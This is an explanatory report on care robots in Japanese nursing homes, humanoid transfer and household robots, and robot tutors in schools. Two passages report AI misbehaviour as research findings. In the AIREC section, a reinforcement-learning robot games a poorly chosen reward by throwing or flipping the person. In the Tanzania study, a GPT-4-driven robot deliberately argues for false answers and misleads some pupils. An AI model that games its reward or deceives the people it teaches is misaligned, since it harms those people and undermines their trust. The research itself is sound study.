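Much of the apparent contradiction between Wright's findings and the economists' comes from the difference in machines. Most homes with robots had monitoring systems, but none of Wright's three robots was one. In the 2017 survey, only 3.3% of homes had a transfer aid that staff don't wear, such as Hug, and 2.8% had a communication robot. A monitoring pad in a bed doesn't need an operator, and staff don't have to wheel it down the corridor or explain it to a resident every afternoon. It can still add work if staff rush to someone who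 has only rolled over.

The studies' dates explain less of the difference. Wright did his fieldwork in the late 2010s, around the time of the 2017 survey, so newer technology can't explain why Eggleston and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion. Newer technology could partly explain the results from 2020 to 2022.

The economists' main result may not contradict Wright's. They found more staff in homes with robots and concluded that the machines complement workers. But homes would also need more staff if robots created extra work, as Wright found, so employee counts alone can't be used to tell which explanation is right. The higher retention and fewer pressure ulcers fit the economists' explanation better, since overworked staff would be more likely to leave and to miss the signs of a sore.

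Both explanations pose a problem for using robots to deal with a labour shortage. A home that hires 12 more care workers may be a better place to live, but it makes the national shortage worse unless those workers would otherwise have left care or never entered it. Part-time jobs with fewer night rounds might attract such people. The studies show that homes with robots employed more people, but not where those people came from.

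Wright and the economists come closest to agreeing about the jobs themselves. Wright warned that robots could make care work less secure and less valued, and make it easier to bring in migrant workers on those terms. The data do show job growth only in non-regular positions, and less demand for experienced staff. However, the 2021 version of the subsidy study notes that more than 60% of non-regular nurses and care workers in custodial homes did not want regular jobs. Homes with robots were more likely to employ foreign workers (21% against 14%), but the subsidy method showed no sign that the robots were the cause.

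### Most of the benefit comes from sensors

The benefits that Japanese officials and news reports attribute to "care robots" come mostly from sensors, such as bed pads, that few people would call robots. Lee and colleagues found that monitoring systems had the strongest link with staffing. Restraint use and pressure ulcers also fell mainly in homes that adopted these systems.

There is less evidence for machines that do physical work. In a government pilot in 40 nursing homes, described by Eggleston and colleagues, transfer aids helped protect care workers' backs but did not make residents more satisfied. Transfer aids that staff don't wear took time to use, as Wright found with Hug, though care workers said these aids improved safety and communication. *A rise-assisting robot extends life space and improves facial expressions* (Kato, Yoshimi and colleagues, 2022) describes using the Resyone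 bed to take residents to more places in and around their nursing home, but the study had only three residents and no comparison group.

Eggleston and her colleagues surveyed more than 700 nursing home managers in January 2020. About 86% agreed that wearable transfer aids reduce workers' physical burden, and 72% agreed that monitoring systems relieve mental stress. Care workers who had used monitoring systems were less positive. In a separate government survey, 42% said the systems reduced their psychological burden, and only 32% said they visited residents' rooms less often.

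## How close are robots to doing a carer's physical work?

The transfer aids that Japanese care homes have bought all need a care worker to use them, whereas household robots in fiction work on their own. Rosie, the humanoid maid in the 1960s American cartoon *The Jetsons*, cooked, cleaned and made the beds for a family. Later films showed similar robots looking after patients. In *Robot & Frank* (2012), a robot cooks, cleans and gardens for a retired burglar who is losing his memory.

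Companies have long advertised such machines before they could build them. In the 1970s Quasar Industries of New Jersey promised a home robot called Klatu that would clean, mow the lawn and walk the dog. Klatu could do less than half of what the company advertised, according to *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿. In May 2026 O'Brien still called a helpful and lifelike home robot "mostly a pipe dream".

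A carer's physical work includes lifting, washing, dressing, feeding, helping with the toilet, keeping the home tidy and noticing when something is wrong. Bed sensors already detect some problems. The most striking results of 2026 were in lifting and tidying, and robots are much further along with tidying.

### Lifting

Japanese engineers have worked for two decades on robots that can lift people. Between 2006 and 2015 they built several two-armed robots, including RI-MAN, RIBA and TWENDY-ONE, and used them for the first robotic transfers of people from a bed to a chair. The strongest could carry up to 80 kg, according to *CART-MPC* (2025), a paper on robot-assisted transfers. But the robots followed a movement fixed in advance, and a carer still did key parts of the job, such as lifting the person's legs.

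*Into My Arms* (Miller, Almheiri and colleagues, November 2026) reported the first bed-to-wheelchair transfer that a humanoid had completed without human help. The robot was AIREC, a two-armed humanoid on a mobile base at Waseda University in Tokyo. It lifted a medical training mannequin from a hospital bed, turned, lowered it into a wheelchair and let go.

AIREC's software learned the movement by reinforcement learning, which means trying actions in a simulation and receiving a numerical reward for good results. Miller and colleagues ran 2,048 simulated bedrooms at once, and the software became competent within about an hour on one graphics card. The hard part was choosing what to reward. At first they rewarded the robot for bringing its hands to the person and the person to the wheelchair. They trained it five times with this reward on a version of the task with a distant wheelchair and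 an obstacle in the way, and only one run ended in a successful transfer. In one of the others the robot carried the person upside down by the ankles, in two it threw the person into the air, and in the fourth it flipped the person over.

To guide the robot, Miller and colleagues then paired points on it with points on the person's body, such as a hand with a shoulder, and rewarded it for bringing each pair together. They also rewarded it for moving the person along a curved path they had sketched from the bed to the wheelchair. The robot kept close to this path early in training and later left it where another movement worked better.

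The remaining guidance stopped the throwing. Miller and colleagues multiplied the reward for moving the person by a number between 0 and 1:

gate = 1 / (1 + e^((d − 0.3)/k))

*d* is the distance in metres between the person and whichever of the robot's hands or forearms is furthest from its intended place, and *k* sets how sharply the gate reduces the reward as *d* grows. The robot gets half the reward at 30 centimetres and almost none well beyond that, so it no longer gains by throwing someone towards the wheelchair.

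With this guidance, all five training runs produced the same style of lift. In simulation, the robot usually succeeded with bodies from 115 to 180 cm tall, and it adapted to weights from 11 to 33 kg. To imitate spasms, the researchers also trained it with random shoves to the person's chest, with a force about equal to the weight of 30 to 50 kg, and it learned to hold the person more tightly.

The test on the real robot was much more limited. The mannequin was 155 cm tall but weighed only 15 kg, about as much as a small child, and the researchers loosely tied its wrists and knees together. AIREC replayed joint movements recorded in the simulation at a third of the original speed, without correcting them as it went. This method only works if the real room closely matches the simulated one. Some replays of the same movement succeeded and others failed, and Miller and colleagues don't give a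 success rate. They present the test as evidence that the movement is physically possible. The main reason for using reinforcement learning is to let the robot adjust to a body that slips or twitches, and that ability remains untested outside the simulation.

AIREC is also too weak to lift most adults. Miller and colleagues estimate that holding a 50 kg person half a metre away would take about 375 newton metres of torque (turning force) from each shoulder, but AIREC's shoulders are rated at 220. They seem to assume that one arm bears the whole person as well as its own 25 kg, since 75 kg × 10 m/s² × 0.5 m gives 375. If both arms shared the load equally, each shoulder would need about 250 newton metres for a 50 kg person and 325 for an 80 kg person, which fits better with the robot's stated maximum load of about 35 kg. Either way, AIREC needs stronger motors, which already exist.

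*CRAB-H* (2026), a proposal for certifying healthcare robots, sketches requirements for a wheelchair-transfer robot. It would have to handle patients weighing 40 to 120 kg, so even the lightest would be more than two and a half times as heavy as the mannequin. The sketch also assumes continuous supervision and a patient who can signal consent, which would exclude some of the people who most need lifting, such as those with advanced dementia.

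The older Japanese robots lifted real people with a carer's help, and AIREC lifts a light dummy without one. The advance since RIBA is therefore in independence, not strength. A carer can already lift a heavy adult with an ordinary hoist. Miller and colleagues argue that a humanoid could use the same hardware and software for many care tasks and go where a hoist can't, such as onto an aircraft. That argument depends on the robot learning the other tasks too. *CART-MPC* instead studies how robots could use the equipment that carers already use, including how to tie its straps.

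### Washing, dressing, feeding and using the toilet

Moving a person's limbs or washing them involves less weight than a transfer but more delicate contact. Miller and colleagues report that earlier work on reinforcement learning for care was done in simulation and dealt with one limb at a time, such as raising an arm or a leg. Researchers have also studied how two robot arms might wash someone who can't leave their bed.

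Feeding robots have reached the market because a machine can do part of the job without touching the person much. Secom began selling a feeding arm called My Spoon in Japan in 2002, and an American one called Obi followed in 2016. Someone else prepares the food and fills the bowls, then the arm scoops up each mouthful and holds it near the user's mouth. These devices give some independence to people who can't use their arms but can eat normally. They can't help someone who forgets to swallow or starts to choke.

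Most of the evidence on robot dressing is about sleeves. In 2023 a team led from Carnegie Mellon University tested a robot arm that pulled various garments onto the arms of 17 volunteers in 510 attempts. On average the sleeve covered 86% of the arm's length. The volunteers held still and had only one arm dressed, while a carer may have to put a whole shirt on someone who is stiff, confused or trying to help.

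Helping someone use the toilet combines most of the other tasks. A robot would have to move the person, undress them, clean them, dress them again and move them back, often at short notice.

### Housework in unfamiliar homes

Tidying a home is the part of a carer's physical work that robots are closest to doing. On 17 September 2026 Brett Adcock, chief executive of the American robotics company Figure, announced a test of its humanoid in 30 rented homes around San Francisco Bay. Adcock (2026) called working in places a robot has not seen before "the holy grail for robotics". Earlier robots had mostly done chores in rooms where their makers had already collected training data.

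Figure tested its Helix 2.5 software on three chores: putting 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, folding four towels and putting them in a basket, and making a bed. Figure had trained it on these chores, but not in these homes or with these toys, towels and bedding. A trial succeeded only if the robot finished the whole job within a time limit, such as three minutes per towel, without anyone stepping in for safety. Figure ran each chore 140 times and compared Helix 2.5 with a version that hadn't first learned from Index, the company's huge collection of videos of people doing everyday things. 박 (2026), in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, copied the counts from Figure's chart.

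| Chore | Successes with Index | Successes without Index |
|---|---|---|
| Making a bed | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
| Folding towels | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
| Tidying toys | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
| All three | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

Figure rounds the last number to 9% in its text. The robot succeeded at least once in every home, and sometimes stepped back and tried again after a failed grasp.

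The jump from 8% to 56% shows that watching people helped this model a great deal. But it overstates Figure's progress since its previous system, Helix 02, because the comparison model started from random settings, while Helix 02 started from a model that had already learned from images and text. According to 爱范儿, Figure also compared the two systems directly, and Helix 2.5 matched in new homes the success rate Helix 02 had reached in a place where Figure had collected training data, with half as much data about the chores. Figure's robot can now enter a new home without rehearsing there, which matters a lot for a product. But it is no more reliable there than its predecessor was in a familiar place, so unfamiliar surroundings can't be the only reason it fails.

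A success rate of 56% is too low for a robot that works alone. If each chore has a 56% chance of success and failures are independent, the robot would complete all three of Figure's chores in a row about one time in six, and five chores in a row only about 5.5% of the time (0.56⁵). To complete five in a row 90% of the time, it would need to succeed at each about 98% of the time. Perfect runs would be somewhat more common if some homes suit the robot much better than others, because those homes would have most of the perfect runs.

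Rivals made the same objection. Tony Zhao, co-founder of Sunday Robotics, which also makes home robots, replied that useful work requires reliability as well as the ability to cope with new places, according to 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026). Sunday's system had folded 778 of 785 garments, or 99.1%. 极客公园 notes that the two results aren't comparable, because Sunday counted single garments while Figure required four towels in a row. If each towel is equally likely to go wrong, Figure's 62% for four towels works out at about 89% per towel, which is much closer to Sunday's rate but still well below it.

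Figure's strict scoring may also understate how useful the robot is. A robot that puts away 12 of 14 toys has saved someone a lot of bending, even though the trial counts as a failure. But an older person who walks unsteadily could still trip on the two toys left on the floor.

Figure ran these tests itself. The best outside assessment is *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review of robots' abilities for the research group Epoch AI. In February 2026, Rivière and Denain judged folding laundry and tidying to be the household tasks closest to real use, partly because robots from another company, Physical Intelligence, had already done them in unfamiliar homes. Robots still cleaned kitchens unreliably, and none had attempted a complete recipe for pasta or salad. They were typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, which matters less for chores a robot can do while its owner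 is out. Rivière and Denain estimated that a robot that folded laundry and cleaned with more than 90% reliability could find a large market at around $20,000.

Figure expects more data to close the gap. When it trained models on one, two, four and eight times as much human video, their errors in predicting the robot's next movement fell along a smooth curve. Because the curve measures prediction errors rather than finished chores, it doesn't show how much video would take the robot from 56% to 90%.

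### Why a body is harder than a towel

To lift a person, a robot has to grip firmly enough to stop them from slipping but gently enough not to bruise thin skin or break a weak bone, and the safe range between the two may be narrow. AIREC has force sensors in its arm joints but can't detect where its arms and chest press against a body. Miller and colleagues regard touch sensing over the whole robot as essential before it lifts people. The latest household robots can sense touch with their hands (Vargas, 2026, *Home robots can already walk*), but a carer also uses their forearms and chest to lift someone.

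Unlike a towel, a person may also have a spasm, grab the robot's arm, try to help at the wrong moment or change their mind halfway. The random shoves in AIREC's training only partly imitate this, because a frightened person pushes against whatever is frightening them, not at random. Miller and colleagues add that a typical neural network isn't guaranteed to keep the robot's movements safe if the situation changes slightly.

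Remote control doesn't solve the problem. Miller and colleagues had an expert control AIREC through a detailed puppet of the robot, but the expert couldn't hold the mannequin securely because it slipped too quickly for them to respond. Robots can also learn by copying an operator's movements. *Dual-arm Motion Generation for Repositioning Care based on Deep Predictive Learning* (2024) describes how Waseda researchers used this approach for smaller movements, such as helping someone sit up in bed. But a robot that only repeats a demonstration has little ability to react when the person does something new.

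Even stopping can be dangerous when a robot is holding a person. When someone had to intervene in Figure's trials, the trial ended, and at worst a towel fell on the floor. AIREC's automatic stops, which freeze it when a joint nears its limits, often went off while it was lowering the mannequin into the wheelchair. A person in that position would be left hanging above the seat until somebody came.

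Carers also lift people so often that a very small failure rate adds up. Some residents in the home Wright studied needed eight lifts a day, so a home with 50 such residents would need 400. A robot with a 90% success rate, which might be good enough for laundry, would fail 40 of those lifts a day. At 99% it would fail four a day, and at 99.9% about one every two and a half days. Not every failure would be a fall, but a home could not accept many that were.

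### What buyers of a home humanoid get

NEO, made by the robotics company 1X, is the best-known humanoid on sale for homes. It costs $20,000 with priority delivery, or $499 a month to rent. *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026) describes it as soft and slow-moving, 5 feet 6 inches (168 cm) tall, and able to run for four hours on a charge.

NEO, 1X's home robot, can do a few things by itself and more with a person controlling it. 1X promised that it would open doors, fetch items and turn off lights from the first day, according to The Robot Report. For a chore NEO doesn't know, the owner can book a 1X employee to control it remotely, and the company uses these sessions to train the software. 爱范儿 reported in September 2026 that operators wearing virtual-reality headsets still handled almost anything complicated, such as taking water from the fridge,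 loading a dishwasher or folding a sweater. A Wall Street Journal reporter who tried NEO around the time pre-orders opened saw it do nothing on its own, according to Particle.news's *1X Opens Preorders for Neo Home Robot*.

1X has started full production at a factory in Hayward, California, and planned to deliver its first NEO household robots to private customers by the end of 2026, according to heise's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*. 1X doesn't seem to have published how many have arrived. Nobody appears to have measured how often NEO completes a chore without an operator, which would be the most useful number for a buyer.

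1X hopes NEO will eventually help older and disabled people but says it is still working on these uses, according to eWeek's *1X's $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026*. A remotely operated robot could still help someone who can't bend down to load a dishwasher and has no one nearby to do it. It wouldn't do much about the shortage of care workers, though, because each hour of chores would take at least an hour of an operator's time. Operators could live anywhere and would save some time by not travelling between homes.

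Few humanoid robots of any kind do useful work yet. Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, estimated that about 20,000 were installed worldwide in 2025 but only a few thousand were working, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). Buyers wanted most of the others for entertainment. The robotics company Figure has built more than 350 of its latest model, but that total doesn't show how many are in homes.

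### A couple with a robot at home

O'Brien describes a robot that already helps with care at home. Brian and Brenda Marquis, both 59, live in Durham, New Hampshire, and have struggled to find enough home carers. He has dementia and has had a traumatic brain injury since a car crash in 2012, and she uses a motorised wheelchair. Their robot, a Stretch 4 made by Hello Robot, is a wheeled machine that some people have compared to a coat rack. A University of New Hampshire laboratory runs it with federal research money.

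Several times a day the robot rolls out from its charging station and asks Brian whether he wants to exercise. If he says yes, it shows him a workout video. It also reminds him to take his medication, eat lunch and drink water. These tasks are simple for a robot. A speaker could give the same reminders, although it couldn't come and find him. O'Brien's report covers one couple, with no comparison, so it can't show whether they would have had to leave their home if they hadn't had the robot.

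Aaron Edsinger, Hello Robot's chief executive, told O'Brien that the plain design suits a practical machine because people expect far too much of anything that looks human. A humanoid could also injure someone with limited mobility if it tripped and fell. Momotaz Begum, the computer scientist whose laboratory runs the robot, says carers do far more than keep people company, and she wants to reduce their burden. Brenda Marquis, who uses a wheelchair, still looks after her husband.

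## Do children learn more with a robot tutor?

Tutoring is physically much easier for a robot than lifting someone. A tutor has to talk, listen, look at the pupil and perhaps point, and a clumsy movement does little harm. Researchers have therefore been testing robot tutors with pupils for years, while robots that lift people have mostly stayed in laboratories.

Schools would like more one-to-one teaching than they can pay for. In a 2021 OECD chapter, Belpaeme and Tanaka cite an estimate that a human tutor raises results by 0.79 standard deviations compared with ordinary class teaching, and that the best tutoring software, which responds to each step of a pupil's work, raises them by 0.76 in some subjects. To justify its price, a robot therefore has to teach better than software on a computer the school already owns, or teach something the software can't.

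*Social robots for education* (Belpaeme, Kennedy and colleagues, 2018), the standard reference on robot tutors, reviews more than 100 articles. It concludes that robots improved both test results and attitudes to learning, and that they did about as well as human tutors on narrow tasks, largely because they were physically present. According to the University of Plymouth's *Robots in education*, the reviewers also warned that speech recognition wasn't yet robust enough.

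Belpaeme and Tanaka give the average learning gain in the 2018 review as 0.70, not far below the 0.79 for human tutors. But the two numbers may not be comparable. The 0.79 is a gain over class teaching, while robot studies have used many different comparison groups, and the choice of group greatly affects the measured gain.

### What a body could add

People tend to pay more attention to a robot in the room than to a character on a screen, and they are more likely to do what it asks. Belpaeme and Tanaka think this is because the brain responds strongly to anything that seems social, and even more strongly if it is physical. A robot can also look at or point to an object while naming it, which helps a child connect the word with the object, and it can act out verbs such as "run".

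Robots may also make pupils less afraid of mistakes. Many people freeze when they have to speak a foreign language in front of a teacher. De Winter and colleagues quote a student who was happy to practise English with a robot because "she is just a toy and I can say whatever I want". Some researchers program the robot to make errors so that errors seem normal. Others ask children to teach the robot, since explaining something helps a person learn it. Belpaeme and Tanaka report that this works best for weaker pupils, possibly because they are no longer the weakest learner in the room.

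These last benefits may not need a body. A chatbot doesn't judge anyone either, and a child can teach a character on a tablet. Only the arguments about attention and gesture depend on a body, and a body can also harm attention, because a child who is watching the robot's face isn't looking at the sum. De Winter and colleagues cite an experiment in which a very sociable robot taught less well than a less sociable one, and another in which people learned less from a physical robot than from an on-screen character.

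Some of the attention a robot gets also comes from its novelty. *Social Robots for Language Learning* (van den Berghe et al., 2019) compared three studies that taught preschool children words in a single session with three that used several sessions. According to Education Next's *Robots Are Teaching Language Skills, But Are They Any Good?*, the single-session studies looked promising, but the longer ones found limited learning. Six studies are too few to settle the question, but the longer ones are closer to how most schools would want to use a robot.

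The same review found that robots improved motivation much more clearly than they improved learning. "If kids enjoy learning, they're going to learn more," Tony Belpaeme told Science News in *Robots are becoming classroom tutors. But will they make the grade?* That may well be true over years of schooling, but few robot studies last long enough to test it. A child can also enjoy a lesson because of the robot without learning much.

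### The comparison decides the answer

Earlier meta-analyses put the average benefit of robots at an effect size of around 0.6, according to *Supplementary data for the paper Social robots in education*, de Winter and colleagues' data page. Many of those analyses combined studies comparing robots with teachers, screens or nothing. Some also counted chatbots as robots or included studies with no comparison group.

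De Winter and colleagues tried to separate these comparisons. They searched until September 2024 for studies that used a physical social robot to teach a cognitive skill, such as vocabulary or arithmetic, and tested people afterwards. They left out studies of autistic people and people with learning disabilities, who may learn differently. They found 146 studies. Of these, 78 had a comparison group, and those 78 included 4,819 participants.

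The last column below shows where an average pupil who learned with the robot would come among 100 comparison pupils, counting from the bottom.

| What the comparison group had | Average effect (d) | Standard deviation of the results | Expected percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teaching | 0.75 | 0.62 | 77th |
| A sham task | 0.38 | 0.40 | 65th |
| A screen | 0.20 | 0.37 | 58th |
| A human teacher, all studies | 0.31 | 0.70 | 62nd |
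| A human teacher, when the robot worked beside a teacher | 0.88 | 0.68 | 81st |
| A human teacher, when the robot replaced the teacher | −0.06 | 0.40 | 48th |

The first row shows only that robots can teach. A worksheet would also beat no teaching.

Comparing robots with screens is the fairest test of whether the robot's body matters, and there the robot's advantage is small. Judging from the published statistics, there were 26 comparisons, which gives a confidence interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.35. Some of this advantage may not come from the body. De Winter and colleagues found that in three of the four studies where robots beat screens by the widest margin, the robot also offered more interactive activities, such as a question-and-answer module. Pupils might have learned as much from a tablet with the same activities.

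The average of 0.31 against human teachers applies to few real classrooms because it combines 18 comparisons in which a teacher and a robot worked together with 27 in which the robot taught alone. If researchers had run more studies of robots teaching alone, the average would have been closer to zero.

Pupils gained more between the first and last tests in studies with more hours of training (a correlation of 0.46), as one would expect from any kind of teaching. Pupils' age made no detectable difference to the robot's advantage, although many people assume that robots suit younger children best.

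### Is a robot beside a teacher really worth 0.88?

An effect of 0.88 would be larger than the estimate for a private human tutor. De Winter and colleagues think combining a robot with a teacher works because the robot can repeat drills and quizzes as often as needed, which frees the teacher to help individual pupils. They recommend that schools use robots to assist teachers, not replace them.

Belpaeme and Tanaka describe a typical study from Iran, in which a small humanoid robot helped teach English to girls aged 12 and 13 by giving feedback on exercises and demonstrating pronunciation. After five weeks, the 30 pupils taught by the teacher and the robot had raised their average vocabulary test score from 13.45 to 39.76. The 16 pupils taught by the teacher alone averaged 30.50.

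The robot group had everything the other group had, plus a robot. Its lessons were presumably also planned around the robot, and the children presumably knew they were part of something special. The study can't show whether a second adult, a tablet quiz or a recording of a native speaker would have done as well. The whole co-teaching average has this problem, because it compares teachers who have an extra resource with teachers who don't. A better test would give both groups a teacher and the same exercises, run by a robot in one group and a tablet in the other.

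How a study forms its groups also matters. De Winter and colleagues deliberately included studies that assigned whole classes or let participants choose their own group. They left out studies whose groups had very different scores at the start, which removes the worst cases. But if a study gives the robot to only one of two classes, and that class has a keener teacher or a better time slot, the difference will look like an effect of the robot.

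Reviewers usually give larger studies more weight because chance affects their results less. De Winter and colleagues weighted every study equally, for the sensible reason that size doesn't guarantee quality. In the largest study, 995 people met a robot briefly and answered three questions about health, and it seems wrong for that to outweigh studies that taught people for weeks. But small studies, which averaged about 60 people here, produce more extreme results by chance, and researchers are more likely to publish the favorable ones. Equal weighting gives those results as much influence as the results of a large, careful trial.

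The average advantage of robots also varied by region, from 0.17 in the 36 European studies to 0.53 in the 42 studies from elsewhere. The gap remained when de Winter and colleagues adjusted for the type of comparison group.

They suspected that some of this might reflect how researchers write, so they had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, an LLM, rate how positively each of the 146 papers described its robot. They repeated the ratings five times with the questions in a different order. The LLM rated European papers as less positive and papers with larger effects as more positive, with a correlation of 0.47 between effect size and rating.

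That correlation alone isn't evidence of bias, since a paper about a robot that worked well ought to sound more positive. Papers whose tone doesn't match their results are more revealing. One Japanese paper stated that its robot was as effective as a human teacher, although the robot's pupils had scored 0.85 standard deviations lower. The study may have been too small to show whether that gap was real. A Dutch study found a benefit of 0.55 standard deviations but focused on the students' view that the robot was of little use. Researchers clearly differ in how they present similar results, and some may also differ in which results they publish.

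The regional gap could also have a more innocent explanation, which is that researchers outside Europe may more often put the robot beside a teacher, as in the Iranian study. The adjustment covered what the comparison group had, such as a teacher or a screen, but apparently not whether the robot worked beside a teacher, so it may not have separated the effect of region from that of the robot's role. De Winter and colleagues have published their data, so someone could check this.

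Most likely, children have learned more in lessons with a teacher and a robot, by a margin smaller than 0.88, and nobody knows how much of that margin is due to the robot.

### The case of the robot that replaces the teacher

In De Winter and colleagues' analysis, pupils learned roughly as much from a robot as from a teacher. The average difference was −0.06 across 27 comparisons, with a confidence interval of about −0.22 to 0.10. The paper calls robots that replace teachers "ineffective", which seems the wrong word when the comparison was with a teacher. A robot that could match a teacher at an ordinary lesson would be a major advance in education.

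The kind of lesson tested limits what this result shows. The robots taught narrow topics that researchers had scripted in advance, sometimes with a hidden operator, and a teacher who has to follow the same script can't do much of what makes teachers useful. Results also varied between studies. De Winter and colleagues cite one in which a robot did better than human teachers at drilling syntax, which the researchers attributed to the robot never tiring, and others in which children learned more from people. An experiment on teaching letters found no significant difference between a robot, a tablet and a human teacher.

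In ordinary classrooms, the robot has to handle unexpected questions and pupils who stop paying attention. De Winter and colleagues mention a poorly resourced community school where pupils struggled with the robot's Western accent and relied on an adult to confirm what it had said. *The use of social robots in classrooms* (2021) reviewed 23 studies conducted in real classrooms between 2000 and 2020. The studies did not show that robots were more effective than teachers or other technology, and keeping a robot working with children for long without human help proved difficult.

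### Seven English lessons with Robin the robot

Most studies of robot tutors are small, and many last one session. *Second Language Tutoring Using Social Robots* (2019) reports a Dutch experiment, led by Paul Vogt, that was designed to avoid both problems and to test whether a robot adds anything to a screen. The researchers registered their hypotheses and methods before collecting data, so they couldn't choose afterwards which results to emphasise.

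The published paper covers 194 children, but the details and scores below come from the draft submitted for review, which covers 192. The children were five or six years old, spoke Dutch and came from nine primary schools. A NAO robot called Robin taught them 34 English words, including numbers, "heavy", "behind" and "climbing", in seven one-to-one lessons of 16 to 19 minutes. They already knew the ideas in Dutch and had to learn only the English words.

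Each child sat on the floor in front of a tablet, with the robot crouching beside it. In the first lesson the tablet showed a zoo, and the robot asked the child in Dutch to put a monkey in its cage. A recorded English speaker then said "one monkey", and the robot repeated the word and asked the child to say it. The child then played games with the word, such as putting one, two or three animals in the cage, while the software checked the answers and the robot gave feedback. Every word came up at least ten times in the lesson that introduced it and again in later lessons.

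The robot ran almost by itself, but software at the time couldn't reliably detect whether a small child had spoken, so a researcher sitting behind the child signalled when the child had answered. The robot praised any attempt, whatever the child had said.

Vogt and colleagues assigned the children to four groups roughly at random, balancing boys and girls. One group had the robot with "iconic" gestures, which resemble the meaning of a word, such as moving both arms back and forth for "running". A second had the robot without these gestures, though it still pointed. A third had the same lessons on the tablet alone. To keep the software identical, the researchers hid the robot in a large bag and played its voice through the tablet's speakers, and none of the children seemed to notice. The fourth group danced with the robot three times and had no English lessons.

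The children took a translation test before the lessons, within two days of the last lesson, and two to five weeks later. They also took a test in which they heard an English word and chose one of three pictures. Guessing on that test would give about 18 points out of 54.

| Group | Children | Words translated into Dutch, before (of 34) | After the lessons | Two to five weeks later | Picture test after the lessons (of 54) |
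|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot with iconic gestures | 53 | 3.4 | 7.5 | 8.2 | 29.3 |
| Robot without iconic gestures | 54 | 3.6 | 7.8 | 8.0 | 29.5 |
| Tablet only | 53 | 3.9 | 7.7 | 8.4 | 29.4 |
| Dancing, no lessons | 32 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 25.0 |

The lessons had a modest effect. Children who had them could translate about four more words than before, and those who danced instead about one more, so roughly two hours of teaching taught them about three extra words out of 34. Low scores are normal when young children have to translate, and the children recognised far more words than they could translate. They also forgot nothing in the following weeks.

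On both tests, the children with the robot scored almost exactly the same as the children with only the tablet. Iconic gestures didn't help either.

With 107 children in the two robot groups and 53 in the tablet group, the confidence interval for the difference extends about a third of a standard deviation either side of the estimate. The experiment had a good chance of detecting an advantage of about 0.5 standard deviations, but it could easily have missed the average advantage over screens of 0.20 that de Winter and colleagues later found. Detecting 0.20 reliably would take around 400 children in each group. A large advantage for this kind of robot over a tablet is still unlikely.

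Vogt and colleagues offer several explanations, and the most persuasive is that the children learned mainly from the tablet. They spent their time looking at the screen, where all the activity took place, and the robot beside them was at best a commentator and at worst a distraction. The researchers wanted more natural conversation, but speech recognition for children was too poor. The experiment is therefore strong evidence about adding a robot to a tablet game, but weaker evidence about a robot that can really talk with a child.

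The gestures also had problems. NAO has three fingers on each hand and can't move them separately. Vogt and colleagues had designed the gestures for a child facing the robot, but the children saw them from an angle. The robot also repeated the gesture every time it said the word, which slowed the lessons.

They also suspect that a human teacher who kept strictly to the same script would have had similar results. A good tutor would notice that one child already knew the numbers and another was lost, and change the lesson.

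### Tutors that can discuss an answer

LLMs are the obvious way to give a robot some of this flexibility, but de Winter and colleagues' search ended too early to include much work with them. *Robot Tutors or Peers?* (Rutatola, Ntahomvukye and colleagues, 2026) tested two NAO robots that used GPT-4 to talk with pupils in Swahili about mathematics. In Tanzania, about half of pupils fail mathematics in the national exam at the end of primary school, and some rural schools have more than 100 pupils for each teacher.

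In the study, 54 pupils in their final year at two state schools (average age 12.7) each worked through five word problems with a robot. The problems came from past national exams, where each had been solved by at most 37% of candidates. A laptop showed each question with a picture. If the pupil chose a wrong answer, the laptop showed a worked solution while the robot talked the pupil through it. Half the pupils had a robot that stood up and introduced itself as a teacher. The other half had one that sat at eye level, said it was learning too and asked pupils to explain their reasoning.

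Average scores on five similar problems rose from 1.13 before the session to 2.86 after it. Pupils taught by a robot acting as a teacher improved by about 2.0 points and those taught by a robot acting as a peer by about 1.4, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Sessions with the peer robot took almost twice as long (36 minutes against 19). Most pupils in the peer group still thought the robot was a teacher, because it seemed too knowledgeable to be a peer.

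Rutatola and colleagues conclude that robots can help pupils learn to solve complex problems. That is probably right, but their study had no group without a robot. The pupils improved by about 1.3 standard deviations, not far above the average of 1.08 in robot studies, where the comparison groups usually improved too. Pupils who spent the same time with the laptop and its worked solutions might have improved as much. The researchers also gave GPT-4 the correct answer and the steps for each problem, so the study doesn't show how well the robot would have taught problems it had to solve itself.

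The more original part of the study tested whether pupils would give up a right answer when the robot disagreed. The robot also asked four very easy questions, such as 8 + 2, and argued against whatever the pupil answered. If the pupil was right, it proposed an absurd answer and gave a reason for it, for example that 8 + 2 is 16 because two eights make 16. On a written test beforehand, 51 of the 54 pupils had answered all four similar questions correctly. But 13 pupils (24%) gave up at least one right answer for the robot's wrong one.

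Pupils said afterwards that they had put aside their doubts because the robot had been right about the hard problems. One had noticed that it always praised correct answers, and so assumed an answer was wrong when it gave no praise. Most saw through the trick, and some assumed it was a test. The "peer" misled seven pupils and the "teacher" six, which is no real difference, though Rutatola and colleagues suggest that the "peer" was more persuasive because nearly all the changes its pupils made were from right to wrong.

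GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the models available in late 2026 hardly ever get primary-school arithmetic wrong, but a robot using a newer model can still mishear a child. If a child says "ten" and the software registers something else, the robot will confidently tell the child that a right answer is wrong, as it did in the experiment. Pupils in Tanzania complained that the robot was slow to reply and sometimes interrupted them. Researchers should also compare the robot with a teacher who makes the same false claims, since children in many classrooms rarely contradict a teacher either.

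The pupils liked the robots, partly because, they said, the robot never raised its voice and didn't hit them when they made mistakes. Those reasons fit the idea that robots reduce fear. The four participating teachers also praised the robot, but saw it as a tutor for individual pupils after class rather than a substitute for themselves.

### Personal conversation or step-by-step help

A Dutch group has studied what makes a robot maths tutor better, using two features that human tutors combine: scaffolding and personalisation. Scaffolding means breaking a problem into steps and giving only as much help as the child needs. With personalisation, the robot brings the child's interests into the conversation.

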